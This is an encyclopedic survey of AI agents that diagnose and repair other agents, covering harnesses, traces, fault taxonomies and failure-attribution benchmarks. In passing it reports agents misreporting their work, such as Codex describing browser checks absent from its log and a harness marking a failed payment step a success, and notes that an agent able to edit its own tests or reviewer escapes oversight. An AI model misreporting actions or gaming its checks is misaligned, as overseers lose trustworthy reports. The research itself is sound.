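# AI agents that debug and repair other AI agents: reliability, auditability and compounding risk

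## What it means for one AI agent to maintain another

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over several steps with tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a search engine. Like other software, agents break and need repair. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies began giving part of that work to other agents. One agent, the *repair agent*, reads the record of a failed run by another, the *maintained agent*. It then looks for the cause, edits the maintained agent's code, prompts or tools, and checks whether the edit helped.

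### Model, harness, trace

A language model alone is a function that takes in context, returns an answer, and carries nothing over to the next call. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore does not count a bare model as an agent. The model becomes part of an agent when surrounding software, called the *harness*, repeatedly prompts it, carries out the action it outputs, and returns the result to it. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four requirements for a harness: this loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The word also has an older use in testing, where an evaluation harness runs an agent on set tasks and grades it, whereas an agent harness operates during the task itself.

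Most repairs change the agent's harness (its prompts, tool descriptions, configuration and control code) because retraining a model is expensive, while anyone with access can edit these files. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system built on this premise, in which four cooperating agents read another agent's failed runs and patch its harness without changing the model.

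All of this work relies on the *trace*, the step-by-step record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step as containing the model's reasoning, its response, the action taken and the result returned by the environment. Fixing one issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and the trace of a long task can fill over a hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

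A *failure* is a run with a wrong outcome, and a *fault* is a defect that causes such runs. A fault can go unnoticed through hundreds of good runs, and a single failure can have several faults behind it. Crashes count as failures, but the harder cases are runs that finish without interruption and give a wrong result, which *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) singles out.

### The repair loop

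In a small example from *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an agent computes a total correctly but stops without saving the required report. This example is enough to walk through the whole process. Suppose the task was to add up a year of invoices and write the result to a file. The agent lists the folder, opens the invoice table, runs a short script that returns the right number, and sends a closing message with the number in it. The harness treats a message without a tool call as the end of the task, so the run ends without crashing, but the file was never written.

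Something has to *detect* this failure. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether behaviour is right, and it can be a test, a checking program, a model acting as judge, or a person. A test for the file's existence would catch the failure, but a model that read only the closing message might well miss it, since the total is correct.

To *diagnose* the failure, the repair agent searches the trace for a command that writes a file and finds none. This rules out a failed write, which would appear as a write command followed by an error and which, Huang and colleagues note, needs a different correction. The repair agent then reads the text that the model had in its context when it stopped. In longer runs a harness compresses old messages to save space, and the instruction to save a file may have been lost in the process; the fault would then lie in context handling. If the instruction was still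 there, the fault may lie in the prompt, the stopping rule or the model. Identifying the agent and the step responsible is called *failure attribution*, and it is much harder in a trace of a hundred steps than in this example.

The *repair* depends on the diagnosis, and even this tiny failure allows several.

| Change | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the run with a note that the file is missing | Rescues this run | The next run can fail in the same way |
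| Add "save the output file before finishing" to the prompt | Reminds the model in every run | The model can ignore it |
| Keep output requirements when compressing context | Keeps the instruction in view | No help if it was in view already |
| Refuse to end a run until the required file exists | Blocks this ending | An empty file satisfies the rule |
| Switch to another model | May end the habit of stopping early | Alters behaviour on every other task |

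Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each turn the same failed run into a success, so a successful edit does not prove that the repair agent found the only cause. The possible repairs also differ in strength. De Macedo calls polite instruction the weakest control. On a benchmark of real software issues, HarnessFix's full set of repairs raised the share of solved tasks from 45.3% to 57.3%, while a version limited to prompt edits reached 48.3%. The test used 100 tasks and GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025.

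A failure similar to the missing report occurred in the same experiments. An agent had to send a payment request in a simulated set of apps, but it left out the recipient's email address, which the documentation it had read required. The harness suppressed the resulting error and marked the step a success. A completion check accepted that mark as evidence of progress, and the agent closed the task even though no payment request existed. The repair that Chen and colleagues describe exposes the error and blocks completion until there is evidence of the request.

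The repair agent, or something else, then has to *verify* the change by rerunning the failed task, along with similar tasks and tasks that the agent used to solve. These reruns can reveal a *regression*, where a change breaks something that worked before. HarnessFix accepts a patch only if it achieves the intended improvement on tasks set aside for this check and keeps regressions under a limit. A fix that passes the available tests is *plausible*, but it is *correct* only if it also does what it was meant to do. For example, a fix that passes the tests but makes the agent save an empty report is only plausible.

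Finally, a person or an automated system must *deploy* the new version, and its traces feed the next round of detection. Commercial tools such as LangSmith Engine now automate parts of this loop. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which decisions a person will review and how to roll back a change.

### Three practices that look similar

An agent that notices its own mistake halfway through a run and tries again is correcting itself. The best-known methods for this, Reflexion and Self-Refine, date from 2023. In Reflexion, the agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and stores it in memory for the next one, without changing the model's weights. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own output in a single session. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists this sort of reflection among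 the core components of an agent. In maintenance, by contrast, a separate agent examines the run, usually once it is over, and aims to make a change that later runs inherit. Some systems fall in between. A second agent may diagnose a failed run and restart it from the faulty step with advice, which puts the diagnosis to use but leaves the maintained agent unchanged.

Some evidence supports keeping the roles apart. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models fail to correct an error in their own output that they do correct when it comes from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average over fourteen open models at 64.5%, and reports that appending "Wait" removes most of the effect. This is weak evidence for using a second agent, because the models are older and were working on single answers, and such a small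 change mostly fixes the problem.

Automated program repair is an older, related field. By 2023 researchers were already using language models to fix bugs in ordinary code, and they soon began using agents too. *DebugHarness* (2026), for example, is an agent that repairs memory errors in C and C++ programs, starting from a crash report and stepping through the program with a debugger. The programs it repairs are not agents. The crash report points to a kind of error, and the debugger can replay the execution exactly. When an agent fails, there is often nothing that points to the kind of error and no way to replay the run exactly. *When Agents Fail* (January 2026) states that agents become much less effective when the system they have to fix is itself an agent.

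Open-ended self-improvement searches over variants of an agent and keeps those that score higher on a benchmark. It doesn't require finding out why any particular run went wrong. Maintenance starts from a failure and aims only to make the agent do what it was already supposed to do. The two share tools and can overlap, especially in agents that rewrite their own code.

### Hard cases

Anthropic's coding agents routinely do something close to editing the repository they run from. In a talk transcript published by the developer Simon Willison, the team behind the coding agent Claude Code reports that Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent inside the chat program Slack, lands 65% of the team's product-engineering changes. People still review the critical ones. Even when a Claude Code session edits Claude Code, the running copy has normally loaded its own program already, so the edit affects the next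 version. It makes sense to call this maintenance only if the decision to accept the change is outside the agent's control, which it isn't if the agent can also edit the tests or the reviewer.

How good such a reviewer is depends heavily on the model and on what it can read. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a Claude Code change with a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that when engineers later reran the company's review tool on the change, with all the relevant repositories provided, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

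An agent and its maintainer are separate agents even when they run on the same model, because each has its own harness, context and task. In HarnessFix's main experiment, GPT-5 mini filled both roles, and the maintained agent's score on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, rose from 43.3% to 61.7%. But two agents running on the same model may share blind spots. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session was not statistically significant. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then added reviewers from other developers. One fresh review by the same model plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two by the same model. Two reviews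 by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Having a different model review a repair does not guarantee a reliable verdict. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, judged correct and incorrect versions of the same code changes. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect versions, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct versions.

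### Why agents are harder to debug than programs

Agents are programs, and *AgentStepper* (2026) applies familiar debugging tools to them, such as breakpoints and step-by-step execution. But someone debugging an agent cannot assume that the same input gives the same behaviour. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of tasks. Repeating an identical evaluation moved the score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model's temperature (its randomness control) to zero did not stop this. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. One agent, built on an open model from 2025, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

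Suppose the report is missing because the agent forgets to save it in one run out of five. A repair that does nothing will then pass a single re-run 80% of the time, and five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes fourteen clean runs in a row to bring the chance that a useless repair passes them all below 5%.

Many failures also raise no alarm. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 reported bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular model response. The largest group, 108 bugs, was silent, giving a fluent answer and a wrong result with no warning. In one case, the coding agent Codex described opening a browser's developer tools and checking network traffic, but the log contained no such actions. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 silent-failure incidents over eight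 weeks in a single production system. The incidents that went undetected longest occurred at the boundaries between parts of the system, for instance between the code repository and the deployed copy.

Part of the agent may also belong to someone else. Providers of hosted models sometimes switch them off, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that they can also change a model's behaviour without changing its version name or address. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) estimates from public code that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date, though by no means all of those applications had visibly broken. One had a dog-breed identification feature that hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

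Sometimes a maintainer can see a fault in the model but cannot fix it in the harness. In another Codex case from the bug study, the agent promised to keep working although its turn had already ended. A user asked for a warning in the harness, but the developer replied that there was little to do except train the model better. Problems that seem to come from the model can also come from the product around it. When users complained in spring 2026 that Claude had become worse, the causes were three product changes: a lower default effort setting, the reasoning bug and a prompt line limiting the length of answers. Anthropic could check its own model service and rule it out immediately, which a maintainer who rents the model cannot do. Even so, it took until 20 April to resolve reports it had begun investigating in early March.

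## What breaks in an agent

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the harness code, a prompt or setting, an outside service, the model's behaviour, how several agents work together, or how the harness handles an unexpected reply. Each needs a different repair. Rewording a prompt won't fix an incompatible library, and new harness code may do little to change how the model behaves. Several research groups have tried to count how often each kind of fault occurs, mostly by reading bug reports and the fixes developers accepted.

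### Code, libraries and outside services

Most of the documented faults are in ordinary software. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes in 40 open-source projects. They sorted them into 34 types under four headings. Infrastructure and reliability is the largest with 155 faults, of which 72 concern the libraries and environment that the agent needs in order to run. Reasoning and control has 86, context and memory 67, and tools and integration 62. (These counts add up to 370, not 385.)

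The headings can be misleading. More than half of the faults under reasoning and control (48) occur where the framework connects to a model provider, for example because of a wrong address or token count. Of the 67 faults under context and memory, 59 involve misread input and only 8 involve storing or retrieving memories.

The most common root cause, at 28.0%, is a mismatch between the data format one component produces and the format the next accepts. Dependency drift is second, at 21.9%, and occurs when the libraries or runtime an agent relies on are no longer compatible with it. The CrewAI framework, for example, depended on a library that does not support Windows, so it could not be installed there. Unstable interfaces to the models account for another 11.6%. In AutoGen, another framework, the agents' requests began to fail after an update to OpenAI's client software dropped a timeout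 parameter. The repair is to change the call or go back to the older version.

Sometimes the faulty code is in a third-party framework that supplies ready-made parts of the agent's harness. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in the core code of LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. A team whose agent hits such a bug has to wait for a new version, patch its own copy or work around the problem.

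*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examines the edits that fixed agents rather than the faults. It covers 930 buggy cases, with 665 from the question site Stack Overflow, 180 from GitHub, and 85 from the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It identifies 23 fix patterns and uses them in a repair system. The most common pattern differed by platform. On Stack Overflow, it was adding a missing operation, such as a step that retrieves data (13.1%). On GitHub, where the agents usually worked already and needed tuning, it was changing a parameter's value. On Hugging Face, it was reconfiguring an external resource, such as a credential or a hosted model (23.3%).

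Only about 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. This figure measures what developers edited, which is not always where the fault was. For example, a new parameter value can compensate for a quirk of the model.

### Prompts, settings and the model

*When Agents Fail*, the January 2026 study, classifies 1,268 bugs from the same three platforms. Its figures for prompts are close to SelfHeal's, at 6.3% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 5.6% on GitHub, but it shares two authors with SelfHeal and draws on similar sources, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Logic errors in the agent's code are the largest group on both Stack Overflow and GitHub (22.6% and 30.2%), and configuration errors account for 18.1% and 16.7%.

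The study attributes 5.9% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 2.3% of the GitHub bugs to the model. In most of these, a developer asked for something the chosen model could not do, such as an image from a chat model. They differ from cases where a capable model fails to follow an instruction. Someone who rents the model can't retrain it, but can switch to another one or add a check that limits the damage.

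These numbers understate how much prompts matter, because a poor prompt tends to make the agent somewhat worse without producing an error, and few people file a bug report about that. The prompt line limiting the length of Claude Code's answers, one of the three causes of the complaints in spring 2026, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found that the line caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only after its engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each.

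### Where the harness meets the model's output

Chen and colleagues studied the model–harness boundary by reading 3,037 much-discussed issues from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. They found 255 boundary bugs, 8.4% of the issues. The most common triggers were a model ignoring an instruction (67 bugs), passing an unexpected value to a tool (62), and replying in a format the harness could not parse (49). Triggers for the other 77 included fabricated statements, empty replies and calls to tools that did not exist.

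The same trigger produces different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model passed an unexpected value to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became endless retries. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of 7. A repair agent that sorted failures by symptom would treat these as three separate problems, although the first fix to try for all of them is checking the value before the tool runs. Ignored instructions are harder to catch, because in 54 of 67 cases they caused no visible error. The replies were well formed, so the harness accepted them.

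In one Gemini-CLI bug, the model described a code change using backticks, which programmers use to mark code. The text was valid, but the harness passed it through a command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command, so part of the description disappeared. Telling the model to avoid backticks would hide the problem only for as long as the model obeyed, whereas passing the text so that the command line doesn't interpret it would fix the bug.

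In other cases, there is no agreement on where the fault lies. In Codex, a main agent started a helper with a copy of the main agent's conversation and a note telling the helper to treat the next message as its task. The helper instead treated the copied conversation as its instructions and tried to start its own helpers. The fault could lie with the model for ignoring the note, or with the harness for copying so much and allowing helpers to start more helpers.

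Users and developers often disagree about such cases. In 168 of the 255 issues, users submitted a harness patch or blamed the harness. Of the same 255, developers merged a harness change in 62, blamed the model in 39, discussed the issue without settling where the fix belonged in 116, and did not respond in 38. When Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file, the user suggested checking the file's version before each edit. A developer answered that the team had tried this and that the model had to improve. Many of these bugs therefore have no accepted answer against which to score a repair agent's diagnosis.

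### Coordination between agents

When several agents share a task, the run can fail even if each agent does its own part reasonably well. Coordination as a category of failure comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* used six expert annotators to study seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Its taxonomy, MAST, groups 14 failure modes under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Misalignment includes guessing instead of asking another agent for clarification, and drifting away from the shared task. Repairing a coordination failure may mean changing what the agents tell each other or who decides when the work is done. The original runs used models such as GPT-4o, so its failure frequencies are out of date, but researchers still use the categories.

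*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses outages in cloud systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the three on these tasks. With the weaker models, repairing one cause may therefore leave several others in place.

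Under MAST, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its next action counts as misalignment. Sebin and colleagues found this in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but it can happen inside a single agent, so it doesn't show that coordination broke down. Odd behaviour in a failed run doesn't always cause the failure, either. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs, and repetition is often sensible in this work, since engineers also check a metric several times to see whether a service has stabilised.

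*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy of how agents fail when they deliberate over several rounds, allows more than one label per run because the causes interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same behaviours occur in runs that end in a correct answer.

### What went wrong in 257 failed runs

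*Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 257 runs that failed in its tests of PROBE, a system that advises an agent on its next attempt. Unlike a set of bug reports, this sample didn't depend on somebody noticing a problem and writing it up. The runs came from benchmarks of business workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym, 106 runs), software issues (SWE-bench, 102) and cloud-service faults (AIOpsLab, 49). Two professional engineers independently read the trace and outcome of each run, without seeing PROBE's diagnosis, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

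| Cause | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient validation | The agent went ahead without properly checking the result | 83 |
| Tool failure | The agent missed or mishandled a timeout, error or invalid output | 47 |
| Wrong state or workflow | The agent acted on the wrong target or left things in the wrong state | 42 |
| Submission | The run broke down near the end, with an incomplete or invalid result | 35 |
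| Retries without progress | The agent repeated actions that were not working | 26 |
| Environment | A missing dependency or other unmet condition blocked the run | 24 |

This table looks very different from the bug reports, where library and installation faults are common, partly because an agent that cannot be installed never reaches a benchmark run. A framework maintainer will encounter the faults that Shah and colleagues counted, while a repair agent that reads traces from a working agent will encounter faults closer to those in this table.

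The table also describes what the agent did wrong without identifying what to repair. A missing check, like the unsaved report, could call for a change to the prompt, the harness or the model. For Gemini-3-Flash, whose failed runs contained incorrect verification far more often than its successful ones, Sebin and colleagues recommend a harness rule that stops the agent from completing a task without evidence.

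Giving each run a single cause also hides some overlap between categories. In one AIOpsLab run, a service had a wrong port setting and the agent submitted its work too early. That run could fit under validation, wrong state or submission.

### A memory fault that isn't one

In a Stack Overflow case from the SelfHeal study, an agent with access to its chat history failed to answer "What's my name?" after the user had told it, but correctly answered "Do you know my name?". The agent could therefore retrieve the name, but the first failure looks like a memory fault, and a repair agent might well start rewriting the code that stores past messages.

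The second answer shows that the name was in storage and that the agent could reach it. The model may have received the name both times but treated the first question as one it couldn't answer. Or the harness may have searched the history using the words of the question and found the right message only the second time, which would be a retrieval fault. A repair agent can distinguish these explanations by comparing the exact text that the model received in the two runs. It should also ask each question several times, since a single success and a single failure could be chance.

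Islam and colleagues attribute the problem to how the model interprets the two wordings, and add that the behaviour varies between model providers. The repair should therefore change the prompt or the model. A reasonable first attempt would be to add an instruction to consult the chat history for personal details, then test it on other wordings.

Forgetting is generally a poor guide to which component is faulty. *When Agents Fail* traces agents that ignored the earlier conversation to the memory component in only 53.33% of cases. Such agents made up 1.6% of the Stack Overflow sample, so the figure probably represents eight cases out of fifteen.

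Other agents have lost track of earlier work for different reasons. In a Codex issue, the harness summarized a long conversation but left out the files the agent had already edited, and the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning made the agent seem "forgetful and repetitive", but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause.

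### What the samples leave out

Crashes are easy to report because they come with an error message that a developer can search for or paste into a forum, and the message often points to where the program stopped. Wrong output gives the developer much less information. Islam and colleagues found crashes over ten times as often as wrong output in their Stack Overflow data and judged the wrong-output bugs significantly harder to debug. *When Agents Fail* reports a much smaller gap on the same site, with crashes at 60.6% and wrong output at 16.6%, so the ratio depends on how the researchers selected and labelled the posts.

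The mix of crashes and silent errors depends on who reports the bugs. Among the boundary bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, 37 of LangChain's 47 were crashes, while Codex's 82 included 2 crashes and 56 silent errors. LangChain's users are developers assembling an agent, often with a model that the framework's parser was not designed for, whereas Codex's users have a finished product and notice when it does a task badly.

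The way the researchers chose faults also favoured ones that somebody had solved. SelfHeal's study left out posts without a known solution, and Shah and colleagues used closed issues and merged changes. Only 37 of their 385 faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks. In their survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had seen. Some asked for more on coordination and on output that is well formed but wrong in meaning.

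Forum data is also ageing. In *When Agents Fail*, posts peak in 2023, and the study notes that developers now tend to ask chatbots instead. A repair agent tested mainly on such posts would face many crashes and outdated libraries, but few of the silent failures that users of finished agents report. Islam and colleagues therefore limited their own benchmark to bugs that give wrong output without an error message, which left 37.

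## Finding the step that caused a failure

Even a maintainer who knows which faults are common has to read a failed run's trace to find where it went wrong, which is slow. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, report spending 20 to 24 minutes on each failed run they annotated. Since 2025, researchers have tried to give this job to a language model, which they call a judge.

### The decisive error

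Most work on failure attribution uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Take a run of n steps, where each step is one agent's turn, and let Z be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Step t qualifies if this changes Z from 1 to 0. Several steps can qualify, and the *decisive error* t* is the earliest of them:

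t* = min { t : Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0 }

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge identifies t* exactly. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the agent that acted at t*, even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's turns.

Suppose a planner, a file agent and a coder have to add up a company's invoices for 2025.

| Step | Agent | Action |
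|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the file agent to find the 2025 invoices |
| 2 | File agent | Opens the 2024 table by mistake |
| 3 | Planner | Asks for the amounts |
| 4 | File agent | Sends the amounts and describes them as figures for 2025 |
| 5 | Coder | Adds them up correctly |
| 6 | Planner | Reports the total |

If the file agent had opened the right table at step 2, the rest of the run would have produced the right total, so t* = 2. A judge might choose step 4 instead, because the trace contains a plainly false statement there. That answer would count as correct for agent accuracy but wrong for step accuracy. The run would also have succeeded if the file agent had noticed its mistake at step 4 and sent the right amounts, but t* is the earliest step where a correction would have been enough. A repair agent that relied on the judge's answer might change how the file agent describes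 its data, and the file agent would keep opening the wrong table.

Other definitions can give a different answer for the same run. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the run never recovers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, consider each agent's role, so the blame moves to a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it. Under their rule, the failure would be traced to step 6 if the planner was supposed to check the year before reporting.

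### Who&When and its early scores

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs and published them in May 2025 as the Who&When benchmark. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and calculations. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed. The CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps, while the Magentic-One runs have up to 130.

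Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15–30% of them before they discussed the doubtful cases. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts read logs and didn't rerun the corrected versions, so each label is an expert's estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge. The first gave it the whole log at once. The second showed it one step at a time and stopped when the judge reported a mistake. The third asked which half of the log contained the mistake, then kept halving that part until one step remained. With GPT-4o as the judge, giving it the whole log was best for identifying the agent responsible, and going step by step was usually best for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. The best average accuracy was 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell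 to nearly zero.

Some of these errors came from miscounting steps rather than misdiagnosing the failure. When Ma and colleagues repeated the whole-log test, GPT-4o gave a step number past the end of the log in 13.8% of the hand-crafted runs and 20.6% of the generated ones. Numbering the steps in the log raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6.0% to 20.7% on hand-crafted runs and from 15.3% to 40.5% on generated runs. The original scores therefore understate how well even a 2024 model could find the step that caused a failure.

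### Scores in October 2026

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on Who&When. The table compares its step accuracies with earlier ones.

| Judge | Tested | Generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2025 | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 2025 | 12.5% | 5.3% |
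| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 2025 | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole log with numbered steps | 2025 | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and annotators' guidance | 2025 | 45.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2026 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | October 2026 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | October 2026 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

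The 2025 judges worked on the full benchmark and received the correct answer to each task. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a test split of 63 generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so the two best scores are 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by a single hand-crafted run, or 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 28 is about 24% to 58%. The models have probably improved on hand-crafted runs since 2025, but the sample is too small to rank the newest ones. The 2026 study did not include GPT-6 Astra.

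Naming the agent that caused a failure remains much easier than naming the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 10. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide which agent's prompt to look at first, but not what to change in it.

The logs in Who&When also leave out something a developer would normally have, the full input that each agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its cases can't be settled reliably from such logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs, settings and system descriptions. With this information, a judge that could search the trace named the right step in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% from outputs alone. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, but the comparison suggests that anyone who wants automated diagnosis should start by recording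 more than outputs. In the invoice example, the file agent's input would show whether the planner's request for 2025 reached it.

### Checking steps against rules

AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the judge evidence to use in deciding which step caused the failure. It first converts the log into a standard format, then writes constraints, which are statements that should hold during the run. Some constraints come from the tools' specifications and any policy the agent must follow, such as a ban on deleting data without the user's confirmation. Others come from the task and what has happened so far.

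Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion to check. In one run from a simulated shop, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counts the available options in the tool's reply and compares the result with the agent's claim, with a guard that limits the check to steps where the agent makes such a claim. Ordinary code can check a count, but vaguer constraints need a language model. AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and evidence. The judge reads the log and the trace, then identifies the first unrecoverable step and picks one of nine categories of cause. It can overrule violations that look irrelevant. Whoever signs off the attribution can also use the log to check the evidence without rereading the whole run.

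Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports gains over prompting alone on an initial set of 115 runs, of 23.6 points in locating the step that caused the failure and 22.9 points in identifying the root cause. The later version of the paper covers 170 runs and shows smaller gains from giving the judge, GPT-5, the added evidence. Step accuracy rose from 29.9% to 42.7% on the shop tasks, but only from 32.6% to 36.4% on Magentic-One's open-ended web and file tasks. On short runs of a cloud-incident agent, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.5%, and the best version there used a checklist of causes without the violation log. Constraints seem to help most where the agent has a written policy and structured tools, which supply definite rules to check. They also raised the cost per run from $0.05 to $0.18 in the cheaper of two configurations.

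A true violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked the run. AgentRx's checks focused on the block, and the judge blamed the filter instead of the lead agent's false assumption.

### Long traces from coding agents

Coding agents pose a different problem because most of the text in their traces is tool output, such as file listings and source code. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs averaging 52 steps, in which tool output made up about three quarters of the text. Their system, also called TrajAudit, hides any tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". Separately, a model reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. An investigating agent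 starts from the shortened trace and this guess, and can reopen any hidden output it needs.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of the runs, against 30.4% for the best earlier methods, and came within three steps in 65.7%. Exact accuracy fell to 34.3% when TrajAudit did not make a guess based on the failed test, and to 38.2% when it did not hide tool output. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at finding the step (55.9%) but worse at explaining the cause. A repair agent needs the explanation too, and Sonnet 4.5's explanations matched the annotators' in only 52.9% of cases.

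Giving TrajAudit a correct solution to the coding task slightly lowered its accuracy, to 49.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solution drew attention to the code edits and away from earlier mistakes in planning or exploration.

These runs are also cleaner than what a maintainer usually sees. Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs and discarded those with ambiguous tasks, tests for unstated requirements, or more than one failing test. They used the last filter because several failing tests can mean several independent mistakes, and it removed 262 of the remaining 364 runs. TrajAudit's accuracy on those messier failures is unknown.

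### Training a model to trace errors

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for the task instead of giving a general model better evidence. The main obstacle was a shortage of labelled failures, so the researchers produced more than 2,000 in two ways. For failed runs, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct answer and had it propose a correction to each step in turn, starting with the first. They replayed the rest of the run after each correction and labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause of the failure. For successful runs, they corrupted a random step and, if that made the run fail, kept the failed run with the corrupted step as its label.

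They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Half the reward depended on naming the right agent and half on how close the named step was to the labeled one. An exact match earned the full step reward, a miss by one step earned 61% of it, and a miss by two earned 14%. This partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, which an all-or-nothing reward would not.

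The trained model identified the step that caused the failure in 20.7% of Who&When's hand-crafted runs, compared with 17.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest general model in the 2025 test. On generated runs, the trained model scored 42.9% and Sonnet 4 scored 40.7%, but when the models weren't given the correct answer to the task, Sonnet 4 led by 38.8% to 37.3%. The newer general models in the table score higher without special training, although on a smaller set of runs. A small tracer may still be worth using because of its price or because it can run on a company's own machines.

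In one example, a team of agents failed to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in a company's figures for early 2024. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The trained version correctly traced it to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. That mistake became visible only at step 11.

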